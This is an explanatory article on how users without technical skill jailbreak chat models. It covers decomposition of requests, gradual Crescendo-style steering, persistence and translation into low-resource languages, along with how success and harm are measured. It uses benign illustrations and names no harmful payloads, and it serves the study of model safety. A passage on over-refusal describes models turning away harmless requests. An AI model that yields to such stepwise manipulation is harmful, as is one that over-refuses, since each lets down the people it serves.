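# Multi-turn, multilingual jailbreaks of chat models by users without technical skill

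## How chat models refuse, and what counts as a jailbreak

A chat model is a large language model that answers questions and follows instructions in conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with making weapons, committing fraud or harassing someone. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request as harmful. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse.

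Much of the research on jailbreaks concerns attackers with technical skill, who compute their inputs with an algorithm or engineer them heavily. In *Speak Easy*, Chan, Ri and colleagues (2025) argue that an average user can misuse a chat model through habits ordinary users already have, such as breaking a question into steps and asking in more than one language. These habits are common. For example, nearly half of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, are in languages other than English. If they are right, every user is a possible attacker, rather than only the few people with technical expertise.

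### How developers train a model to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents, and that collection holds plenty of material that no developer would want the model to repeat on request. Refusal comes afterwards, in what developers call post-training. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning: the developer collects prompts together with good replies and adjusts the model until it tends to produce those replies. If some of the prompts are harmful and the replies to them are refusals, the model learns to refuse as well. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises, which in a more compact notation is

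$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the wanted reply, |D| is the number of such pairs in the data D, and P is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to the whole reply. P is the product of the probabilities of the reply's successive words or word fragments. The data combine ordinary questions and answers with harmful prompts and refusals, and a low loss means that the model gives the wanted replies a high probability. The same paper cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that making refusals about 5% of the data is often enough for the model to reply safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. The model evidently generalises from a small sample, but the formula does not guarantee that it generalises to requests that look unlike the sample.

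Developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning. *RISA* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT with written demonstrations and human rankings of the model's outputs. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model to predict which reply people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to push the chat model towards replies with a high predicted score. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces part of the human feedback with feedback from a model. The model criticises and revises its own replies using written principles, and is then trained on the revisions.

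Stronger training of this sort also causes over-refusal, where the model refuses a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, because it resembles a harmful one. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes how the same procedures produce both better resistance to harmful requests and exaggerated refusal of benign ones. A developer therefore cannot simply strengthen refusal until jailbreaks stop. The mechanism of refusal also differs between models. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three open models of eight or nine billion parameters to refuse by three different methods and found that the method, and not only the data, changed how the model computes a refusal internally. None of the methods met all three of their goals: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, safety without a loss of general ability, and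 behaviour that small edits can correct.

Another weakness of the training is that it can make refusal depend on how a request is worded. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI had traditionally taught its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the intent the prompt conveyed. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for the same technical information about fireworks in two wordings. It answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

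Their remedy, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, shifts the focus from the request to the reply. During reinforcement learning, each reply receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, r = h · s. A detailed and useful answer that seriously violates the policy gets a reward of zero, while a safe answer that declines the dangerous part and offers an alternative can still score well. For illicit requests, the policy's test is now "meaningful facilitation", meaning whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. This helps when a user hides the purpose of a single question. It is less clear whether it helps against decomposition, the splitting of one request into several questions that each look harmless, because replies that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable in combination.

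### Filters around the model

The model's own training is only one of the defences a user meets. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) separates defences that alter the model from defences that a company adds on top of it. Filters are the most widely used kind of added defence. An input filter is a separate classifier that checks the user's message, and an output filter checks the reply. A filter can stop a harmful answer after the model has failed to refuse, and the company can adjust the filter without retraining the model. Some filters now judge the reply together with the conversation that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built at Anthropic.

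The same model can have different safeguards in different configurations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards for high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The name of a model therefore does not fully describe what an attacker faced.

Last year's result also doesn't describe this year's model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says in its safety overview for Astra that the improvement extends to longer trajectories. These figures come from the company's own tests, but they are a reason to give the model and date with every success rate.

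### Turns and conversation history

A turn is one user message together with the model's reply. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the reply at turn t as

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

where M is the model, q_t the user's message at turn t, and H_{t-1} the conversation history, meaning all the messages and replies before that turn. After each reply the history grows by one pair: H_t = H_{t-1} ∪ {(q_t, r_t)}. At the start it is empty.

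In a harmless three-turn conversation, a user asks which herbs grow on a shady windowsill, and the model names mint, parsley and chives. The user asks how often to water the second one, and the model gives a figure for parsley. The user then types "And in winter?", and the model answers that every ten days is enough. The last message, q_3, mentions neither a plant nor water. The model can answer it only because it also rereads the history H_2, which includes its own earlier replies. In a fresh conversation, the same model M would probably respond to these three words by asking for clarification, because it would have no history to read.

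Suppose, for illustration, that the developer had trained the model to refuse advice on watering parsley in winter. The user would have obtained that advice without writing the forbidden request in any one message. A filter that checked only q_3 would have found nothing to block, and one that checked only r_3 would have found a remark about ten days. Zhang and colleagues write that many safety mechanisms work best when the harmful intent is explicit and sits in a single turn. They add that an attacker does not need every reply to be harmful, since early turns may only set a context.

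Scoring an attack raises the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues allow for evaluating either the latest reply, E(r_t, x), or the whole conversation, E(H_t, x), where x is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants. In the parsley case, the two evaluations could well give opposite results.

### Measuring a jailbreak

Experiments usually use the direct request as a baseline, meaning the harmful request stated plainly in one message. Models sometimes comply even with these. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 388 direct requests on commercial models of that year. GPT-4 complied with 8.0%, GPT-3.5 with 1.8% and Claude 2 with none. An attack's effect is the increase in compliance over this baseline.

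The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful, and the judge is the person or model that makes this decision. Mazeika and colleagues define the rate for one harmful behaviour y, an attack method g and a target model f as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f_T(x_i), y)$$

The method g produces N test inputs x_i, the model answers each with up to T tokens (words or fragments of words), and the judge c returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The success rate is the average of these scores. Rates from different papers are seldom directly comparable, because papers differ in T, in the judge and in what they count. Mazeika and colleagues found that the choice of T alone could shift the rate by up to 30% under the judges used in earlier work, which searched replies for set phrases. Many earlier classifiers also misjudged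 unusual replies, such as those that open with a refusal and then comply. Zhang and colleagues instead report the percentage of behaviours for which the attack obtains a successful reply within a fixed limit on turns and retries. They found that scoring the same conversations with different judges changed the measured success substantially.

Most of the experiments use a few standard sets of test requests. AdvBench, from Zou and colleagues, contains 500 harmful strings that an attacker tries to make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions. HarmBench contains 510 behaviours, 400 with text alone and 110 with an image. Mazeika and colleagues wrote them using the usage policies of four AI companies as a guide. For work across languages, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides MultiJail, a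 set of 315 English prompts that native speakers translated into nine other languages.

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. Those with white-box access have the model's parameters and can compute how each change to the input alters the output. The algorithm of Zou and colleagues needs this access to the models on which it prepares its attacks. Attackers with black-box access can only send text and read the reply. They cannot see the parameters, word probabilities, safety classifiers or system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places before the conversation).

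An ordinary user, meaning someone who uses the normal chat window and knows nothing about machine learning or published jailbreaks, has only black-box access. Black-box experiments do not always reproduce that user's conditions. For *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) ran their automated tests through the developers' programming interfaces, where the chat product's system prompt may be missing. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that claude.ai's system prompt strengthened Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. A success rate measured through a programming interface may therefore overstate how often the same words would work in the chat window.

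### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

Models learn most languages in the first stage of training, from whatever text is available, but safety training has concentrated on English. Deng and colleagues attribute the multilingual problem to this mismatch, because a model may understand a request in a language in which it has had little training in refusing. They sort languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for training. High-resource languages, such as Chinese and Italian, each make up more than 1% of the archive. Medium-resource languages, such as Arabic and Korean, each make up between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource languages, such as Bengali and Swahili, each make up less than 0.1%.

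The measure is based on web text rather than number of speakers, so the low group can include widely spoken languages such as Bengali, which has about 285 million native speakers according to Deng and colleagues. Shares of web text also vary widely within the group. Marx and Dunaiski list Afrikaans and Kiswahili (Swahili) at 0.0095% each, isiZulu at 0.0011% and isiXhosa at 0.0007%. Afrikaans has about a tenth of the threshold share and isiXhosa less than a hundredth, so a model is unlikely to handle the two equally well. A model that understands a language too poorly to recognize the harm in a request may also be unable to give a usable answer to it.

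### Bypassing safeguards with and without intent

Deng and colleagues distinguish users who deliberately try to defeat the safeguards from users who bypass them unintentionally, such as a Bengali speaker who writes in Bengali because it is her language. The researchers simulated the unintentional case by sending the translated prompts unchanged, and the deliberate case by combining each prompt with a well-known English jailbreak text from a public website. The rates of unsafe replies for 2023 models were as follows:

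| Model and setting | English | Average of nine other languages |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, unintentional | 0.63% | 10.19% |
| GPT-4, unintentional | 0.95% | 5.96% |
| ChatGPT, intentional | 72.06% | 80.92% |
| GPT-4, intentional | 28.25% | 40.71% |

These figures are history. Marx and Dunaiski found that translation alone, in a single message, has become mostly ineffective against more recent models.

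The distinction is useful, but the experiment draws it awkwardly. The prompts in the "unintentional" setting are still harmful requests, so only the bypass is unintended. Someone who deliberately translates a harmful request because it failed in English also sends the same words as a speaker of that language who intends no bypass. Deng and colleagues class the first person as intentional in their discussion, but their measurements cannot distinguish the two. *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise classifies intent by whether the input contains a jailbreak template. Both experiments therefore place the ordinary user in the claim examined here, who means to do harm but knows no template, on the "unintentional" side.

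### Failing to refuse and enabling harm

A reply that isn't a refusal can still be unhelpful. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model makes a reasonable attempt at the requested behaviour, and a vague or mistaken answer might meet that standard. HarmBench includes some behaviours that a person could accomplish with a search engine, and a successful jailbreak in those cases may give the attacker little extra help.

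A jailbreak can also make the model's answers less accurate. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that scatter the request across a text and disguise the output. A plain conversation doesn't need this disguise and may well reduce accuracy less, but that would have to be measured.

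The quality of the answer matters most to an attacker without specialist knowledge, because they cannot spot its errors or fill its gaps. Chan and colleagues therefore report HarmScore, which rates how actionable and informative a reply is, alongside the attack success rate.

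## How the harm in an answer is measured

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse to give advice on pruning roses, and a user gets past the refusal. The model might reply with an accurate pruning guide, a paragraph on the history of the rose, or a confident guide that gives the wrong month. A measure based only on whether the model refused would count all three replies as successful jailbreaks, although only the first would help the user prune a rose.

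A missing refusal still matters to a developer because it shows that the training failed. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) note in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* that a model should refuse some requests, such as threats against identifiable people, even if its answer would be poor.

Researchers have built stricter judges to separate useless replies from dangerous ones. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), one judge counts even partial compliance as a success, but replies are also rated for harm from 1 to 5, and only those rated 4 or above count as truly harmful. StrongREJECT, a graded judge from 2024, gives a refusal zero and rates any other reply for how convincing and how specific it is. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the two ratings combine into a score between 0 and 1. Under the rubric,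 reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge is instructed to pick the higher rating when in doubt. Instead of scoring replies, *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Wu et al., 2026) sorts them into five classes: rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful.

HarmScore is also a graded measure, but its developers first asked people which features of a reply make it harmful.

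### Which attributes make a reply harmful

Chan and colleagues began with four candidate attributes. An actionable reply gives clear instructions in an order a person can follow. An informative reply contains details relevant and significant to the question. A coherent reply reads as a connected whole, and a concise one uses no more words than it needs. In the rose example, "cut each stem just above an outward-facing bud" is actionable, and explaining why the cut belongs there is informative.

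They took ten harmful requests with replies from HarmBench's validation set, choosing pairs labelled as successful jailbreaks in at least 12 of 14 existing ratings. They edited each reply by hand until it had all four attributes. Each attribute can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. GPT-4 removed attributes one at a time to produce a variant of each reply for every combination, 160 in total. Twenty students rated 48 variants each, so every variant received six ratings. The students marked which attributes they saw and whether the reply had no, moderate or high potential for harm if an average user without specialised knowledge followed it.

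Chan and colleagues used Lasso regression to find out which attributes predicted the harm ratings. Like ordinary linear regression, Lasso gives each predictor a weight, but it minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, λ Σ|w_j|. The penalty pushes the weights of weak predictors to zero.

| Attribute | Agreement between raters (Fleiss' kappa) | Lasso weight |
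|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Actionability | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Coherence | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Conciseness | 0.21 | 0.00 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Chan and colleagues describe the agreement as strong because every kappa is above 0, but that shows only that the raters agreed more than expected by chance. The raters agreed only weakly on which replies were concise, and that noise may have helped push the weight for conciseness to zero.

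The large weight for informativeness is also partly due to how the researchers defined it. Their instructions to GPT-4 described uninformative answers as vague and off-topic, and gave the example of a remark about scented bath bombs in reply to a question about explosives. Their example of a reply with no potential for harm is almost the same remark. An off-topic reply can hardly be harmful, so the researchers were bound to find that informativeness had some effect. The finding that actionability adds something beyond relevance is less trivial, but it is based on variants of only ten replies.

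### The formula

HarmScore combines the two attributes with the largest weights. For a request Q and a reply R, its intended form is

$$\mathrm{HarmScore}(Q,R) = \mathbb{1}[R \cap S = \varnothing] \cdot \sqrt{f_A(Q,R) \cdot f_I(Q,R)}$$

Here f_A and f_I are scores between 0 and 1 for actionability and informativeness, and S is a list of typical refusal phrases. The first factor is 1 if the reply contains none of these phrases and 0 otherwise. The paper prints "≠" where the formula above has "=", which would give zero to every reply that complied and a positive score to refusals. This is evidently a misprint, because the paper's explanation beside the formula describes the opposite.

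The score is the geometric mean of actionability and informativeness, which is the square root of their product. A reply with an actionability of 0.49 and an informativeness of 0.81 scores √(0.49 × 0.81) = 0.63. If either value is 0, the score is 0. An ordinary average would give lopsided replies a higher score. For values of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 0.5, while the geometric mean gives 0.3. The geometric mean fits the idea that instructions on the wrong subject are as useless to an attacker as facts that lead to no action.

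Two small language models supply f_A and f_I. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for each attribute. The training data were pairs of replies to the same question, one with the attribute and one without it, according to labels from GPT-4. Training raises the probability that the model ranks the right reply higher,

$$\Pr[y_w > y_l \mid x] = \sigma\big(f(x,y_w) - f(x,y_l)\big)$$

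where x is the question, y_w the reply with the attribute, y_l the reply without it, and σ the function 1/(1 + e^{-z}), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. This procedure teaches the model which of two replies is better, but it doesn't fix what a value such as 0.63 means. HarmScore is therefore safer for comparing replies than as an absolute amount of harm. It also gives both attributes equal influence, although the regression gave informativeness about four times the weight of actionability.

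When Chan and colleagues apply the measure to their own attack, the evaluation is somewhat circular. The attack collects several replies and keeps the one that looks most actionable and informative, using models that they trained by the same procedure on different data. This gives the attack an advantage, because the measure rewards the same qualities.

The list of refusal phrases is cruder than the two models. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) explains that a short list misses many refusals, while a long one flags answers that aren't refusals. For example, if "I cannot" is on the list, a full pruning guide containing "I cannot stress enough how sharp the blade must be" would count as a refusal and score zero.

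### Agreement with human judgement

To validate HarmScore, Chan and colleagues sampled ten requests from each of six HarmBench categories and collected replies under six attack conditions, which gave 360 request-reply pairs. Twenty-seven graduate students labelled the replies as harmful or not harmful, with three labels for each pair. Their agreement (kappa = 0.622) was higher than in the attribute study. The researchers then correlated these labels with HarmScore, the verdicts of a GPT-4o judge, and the verdicts of HarmBench's own classifier.

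| Category | HarmScore | GPT-4o judge | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 0.881 | 0.864 | 0.762 |
| Illegal | 0.780 | 0.696 | 0.666 |
| Harmful | 0.695 | 0.679 | 0.615 |
| Harassment | 0.715 | 0.690 | 0.518 |
| Cybercrime | 0.761 | 0.870 | 0.650 |
| Misinformation | 0.424 | 0.501 | 0.550 |
| Overall | 0.726 | 0.723 | 0.638 |

HarmScore matched human judgement clearly better than the HarmBench classifier did, but its overall lead of 0.003 over the GPT-4o judge is negligible. Each category contains only 60 pairs, so the smaller differences between categories may also be due to chance.

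HarmScore may have done poorly on misinformation because many of these requests ask for a finished text, such as an article that argues for a false claim. The article gives the reader no steps to follow, so its actionability is low, even though the attacker has received what he wanted. Chan and colleagues give the same explanation for cybercrime, where HarmScore also trailed the GPT-4o judge.

Another weakness is that the formula has no term for harm itself. It measures whether a reply is useful for the request, on the assumption that a useful reply to a harmful request is harmful. The validation study's instructions include a case that casts doubt on this assumption. The request is for an email that coaxes personal data out of someone, and the reply is a list of tips on writing emails, such as to be polite and tell the truth. The reply has clear steps and stays close to the subject, but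 it would be of little use to a fraudster.

Chan and colleagues' results on medical requests may show the same problem. When they put 450 such requests directly to GPT-4o, the judge counted 7.3% of the replies as successful jailbreaks, but the mean HarmScore was 0.376. They suggest that success is hard to assess for specialised questions, which often draw actionable and informative replies. Many of the replies may also have been safe advice. Newer models that decline the dangerous part of a request and offer a safe alternative would make this ambiguity more common.

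### Whether jailbroken answers are correct

HarmScore would also give a high mark to the confident pruning guide with the wrong month. Chan and colleagues state in a footnote that they follow HarmBench in prioritizing relevance over correctness. This is reasonable for misinformation, since the attacker wants false content, but it can make a failed attack look dangerous when the attacker wants working instructions.

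Wu and colleagues tested how often judges make this mistake. They collected 154 replies from experiments in which a model was offered several ways to respond to a harmful request and chose to give an answer that looked harmful but contained deliberate errors. StrongREJECT counted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks. A plain language-model judge counted 57.8%, or 57.1% with web search. Wu and colleagues' own method, SEAV, which splits a reply into steps, checks each step against web sources and then checks their order, counted 42.2%. Nobody verified the errors reply by reply, so a few of these answers may have been usable. The test did not include HarmScore, but HarmScore probably has a similar weakness, because its attributes closely resemble StrongREJECT's ratings for conviction and specificity.

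They also reordered the steps in 137 harmless wikiHow guides so that at least one step came before something it depended on. Among guides whose original version each method had accepted, StrongREJECT changed its verdict on only 1.5% after the reordering, compared with 61.0% for SEAV. Chan and colleagues' definition of actionability requires a logical order, but their validation did not test whether the scoring model detects an incorrect order.

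When Wu and colleagues applied SEAV to replies that existing datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks, it rejected 51.0% of the sample from JailbreakBench, 34.7% from WildGuardMix, 22.1% from GPTFuzz and none from JailbreakQR. Each sample held only 49 to 77 replies, and the original labels may have been correct where SEAV disagreed with them. The tests covered only single replies in English, so they do not show whether an attacker can assemble a correct answer from several partial ones, perhaps in several languages.

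How much accuracy does a jailbreak actually cost? Judging a harmful answer takes expertise, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers, mostly in biology and mathematics. They made models refuse these harmless questions, jailbroke the models, and checked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

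$$\mathrm{JTax} = \frac{\mathrm{BaseUtil} - \mathrm{JailUtil}}{\mathrm{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the share of questions that the unrestricted model answers correctly. JailUtil is the share of correct answers among the questions that the jailbroken model doesn't refuse. The tax is the drop from BaseUtil to JailUtil divided by BaseUtil, so if accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%.

The tax varied widely between attacks and had no clear relation to their success rates. It reached 92% on mathematics for an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, but was small for attacks that fill a long prompt with example dialogues. An attack that translated the questions into languages such as Chinese, Serbian and Swahili reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on the hardest competition mathematics by more than 40%. The errors weren't always easy to spot. In one example, a jailbroken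 model explained its reasoning in detail and arrived at 7 kilograms, when the right answer was 20.

Newer models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to Anthropic's Claude models on five sets of harmless biology questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the test, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for more capable models when they compared Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The choice of attacks may explain part of the difference, because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks in the Claude study disguise text with a cipher, and the stronger models were better at decoding it. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking and kept the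 best result, which lowers the measured loss.

Jailbreaks without a cipher only slightly reduced the accuracy of every Claude model above Haiku 4.5, usually by less than a tenth. Losses also grew with the amount of text that a jailbreak added. A user who simply asks questions adds little text and no cipher, so these results suggest that the loss would be small. However, none of the 28 jailbreaks was an ordinary conversation or a translation, and the study covered one family of models. Given the older result on translation, asking in another language may still reduce accuracy.

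### What a jailbreak adds to a web search

HarmScore is based only on the request and the reply, so it doesn't measure whether the attacker could have found the same content with a search engine. Some jailbroken content may already be public, since in *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) over 80% of the most harmful replies got the top rating for similarity to known crimes. However, ChatGPT both found the cases and rated the similarity.

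A better test compares people who have a model with people who have only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with novices who worked on biology problems at a computer, some for up to 13 hours. Those with access to models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four tasks also had a comparison group of experts without access to models, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

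Models made much less difference to physical work. In a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that model the production of a virus. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of those with both models and the internet, and by 6.6% of those with the internet alone. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, models raised the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so they may have had no effect or even reduced it.

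The models helped with parts of the work. Participants who had them succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than those who didn't, and more of them completed each of almost all the intermediate steps. On a task that required analyzing genetic sequences, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models ordered their materials for that task earlier, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

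The models in this trial ran without safety classifiers, so participants faced fewer barriers than a user who first has to get past a company's filters. For laboratory work with models of that generation, the trial suggests that a novice who gets a reply with a high HarmScore may still be far from getting a result. Fraud, harassment and propaganda are different because the text itself can do the damage, without any practical skill from the user. A model can also write a new message for a particular victim, which a search engine can't do. HarmScore is least reliable for these harms, since such a message may contain no instructions.

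## Spreading a request over several turns

A user can keep talking after a refusal. Researchers call most of these continued attempts "multi-turn" jailbreaks, but the term covers three methods. Decomposition splits a request into harmless-looking questions. Gradual steering moves the conversation in small steps from a harmless topic towards the refused one. Persistence rephrases or repeats a refused request until the model complies. A single conversation can combine these methods, but they work for different reasons.

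Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse all help with opening a lemonade stand. If a user asks directly for a plan, the model declines.

### Decomposition

The user now asks how much sugar goes into a litre of lemonade, what a folding table costs, when the local park is busiest, and how much people pay for a cold drink. A cook, a camper, a jogger and an economics student might each ask one of these questions. Together, the answers make up most of a plan for a lemonade stand.

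Refusal fails here because no single message shows the intent. A question about sugar doesn't resemble the requests the model learned to refuse. If the user asks all four questions in one conversation, the model processes the earlier ones again each time and could in principle detect the pattern. If the user opens a new chat for each question, the model has no earlier questions to process, and even a guard model that checks whole conversations gets only a question about sugar.

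Decomposition also requires the user to know what the parts are. Someone who has never heard of street-trading permits won't ask about them, so the finished plan will leave them out. The user could ask the model to list the steps, but that is close to the direct request, and the model may well refuse. The user also has to fit the answers together, for example by working out whether the price covers the cost of the sugar.

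### When every part is harmless

If every sub-question is harmless and any textbook answers it, it isn't obvious that the model has failed. In the example, the developer trained the model to refuse to plan a lemonade stand, but the user obtained a recipe and some prices. A model that refused to discuss lemonade would be over-refusing, because it would turn away many cooks to stop one stallholder who could find the recipe in a cookbook anyway.

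The counterargument is that a model can give more help than a textbook. A library also contains all the parts of the plan, but the reader has to choose the right books and combine the information in them. A model can correct a beginner's misunderstandings, adapt each answer to the last, and point out what the beginner forgot to ask. The experiments on novices in biology suggest that this help matters, at least for work at a computer.

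Whether the model has failed therefore depends on whether the conversation gave it reason to see the purpose, and whether its answers together made the harmful act materially easier than a web search would have. If the user mentions the stand in the second message and the model still helps with the fourth, it has failed in the ordinary way, however innocent the fourth question looks. If the purpose never shows and the answers add nothing to what a cookbook contains, the model has behaved correctly. It is harder to judge the model when the purpose never shows but the combined answers materially help with the harmful act. A model could avoid that outcome only by refusing many innocent users who ask the same things, so the developer has to decide how much of this risk to accept.

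A judge that reads all four answers together, rather than only the last, may still count the jailbreak as a success even if the user learned nothing he couldn't have found in a cookbook.

### Gradual steering

In gradual steering, the model eventually writes the refused content itself. The user might ask about the history of street trading, then about lemonade sellers in the nineteenth century, then about how one of those sellers set up her stall. Finally, he asks the model to update the description to the present day. Each message asks for only a little more than the model has already given, so the earlier replies make the next step look like a natural continuation.

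Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) developed the best-known version, Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. It opens with a general question related to the goal. Each later message refers back to the model's own reply and asks it to go slightly further. The user's messages contain little or nothing that a filter could recognise as harmful, because the model supplies the harmful text. The researchers compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. They think it works on language models because a model tends to follow patterns and gives weight to recent text, especially its own.

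One experiment tested the role of the earlier turns on Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, using a mild request for a paragraph containing a swear word. The user asked first for a short history of swearing, then for a short history of one particular swear word, and finally for a paragraph using that word, referring to it only as "it". Compliance was measured as the probability that the model would begin its reply with "Sure" rather than with "I", the usual start of a refusal. That probability was 99.9% after both earlier steps, but 17.3% without the opening question about swearing in general. When the last message named the word instead of saying "it", the probability fell below 1%, even after both earlier steps.

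The last result shows how much the outcome depended on leaving the word out of the final message. The researchers also fed the model its own previous reply one sentence at a time. The probability of compliance rose as they added sentences, except for those that referred back to the nature of the task, for instance by noting that the word was controversial. It still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence. These results cover one mild request and one model from 2023, and the first word of a reply is only a rough guide to the rest.

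Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked inside a model for the reason these jailbreaks work. A language model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. The researchers trained a small classifier to tell representations of harmful replies from those of harmless ones, using 2,400 single-turn examples of each. They then took the final replies from five successful Crescendo conversations and passed them through Llama-3-8B again, varying how much of the earlier conversation came before each reply.

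The classifier tended to label fewer tokens of the same reply as harmful when more turns preceded it. Adding just one earlier turn usually accounted for most of the change. When the direct request replaced the conversation, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose sharply. This fits the idea that a gradual approach keeps the model in a state associated with harmless talk. However, the classifier was trained only on single-turn examples, so it may have picked up some other difference between conversations and single messages, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. The sample of five conversations is also very small.

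The same study also tested a version of the model trained with "circuit breakers", a method that disrupts the internal representations of harmful content. In its developers' tests, the method had reduced the success rate of single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average. In this study, automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded in 54.2% of trials. The two tests used different requests, and each Crescendo attempt allowed up to ten turns and ten retractions of refused messages, so some of the gap may come from extra tries rather than the gradual approach.

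### Persistence

Persistence requires no plan. The user asks for help with the lemonade stand, is refused, and asks again more politely, with a reason, or in the same words. This can work because a model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a message one time and answer the same message the next. Rewording also helps, since some wordings are less similar than others to anything in the refusal training.

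If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

$$P(n) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each try were independent, a model that refuses 95% of the time would have about a 40% chance of complying at least once in ten tries.

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,389 conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims. They wrote the user's messages in advance, so repeated tries of one conversation differed only in the model's random choices. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a GPT-4o-mini judge counted 69.6% of the conversations as successful in one try, 84.9% within five and 88.5% within ten. If every try had an independent 69.6% chance of success, 99.7% of the conversations would be expected to succeed within five. The shortfall suggests that some conversations succeed almost every time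 and others almost never, in which case repetition mainly helps with those in between.

More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. When Song and colleagues compared the GPT judge's verdicts on this model's replies with human labels, the judge agreed with people on 88.6% of replies but wrongly flagged 13.3% of the harmless ones. If such errors fell at random, about three quarters of the conversations that failed all ten tries would still be counted as successes. The errors probably cluster on certain replies, which would make the effect smaller, but any success rate "within ten tries" is somewhat inflated by them.

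Crescendo also relies on persistence. When the researchers ran it by hand, they made up to four attempts per task. If the model refused, they edited the message and sent it again where the chat window allowed it, which removed the refusal from the conversation history. Their automated version has GPT-4 write the messages, for up to ten rounds per run, and retracts a message after a refusal. Against GPT-4, it succeeded in 56.2% of runs on average across 50 requests from AdvBench. With ten runs per request, it succeeded at least once on 98.0% of the requests. People tend to quote the larger number, but it can take up to a hundred messages for a single request. Both figures are for a model now several generations old.

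*AutoAdv* (2025) reports a similar contrast for an automated attacker that revises its approach after each reply. The attacker succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. Five turns also give it more attempts, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a conversation from the benefit of trying again.

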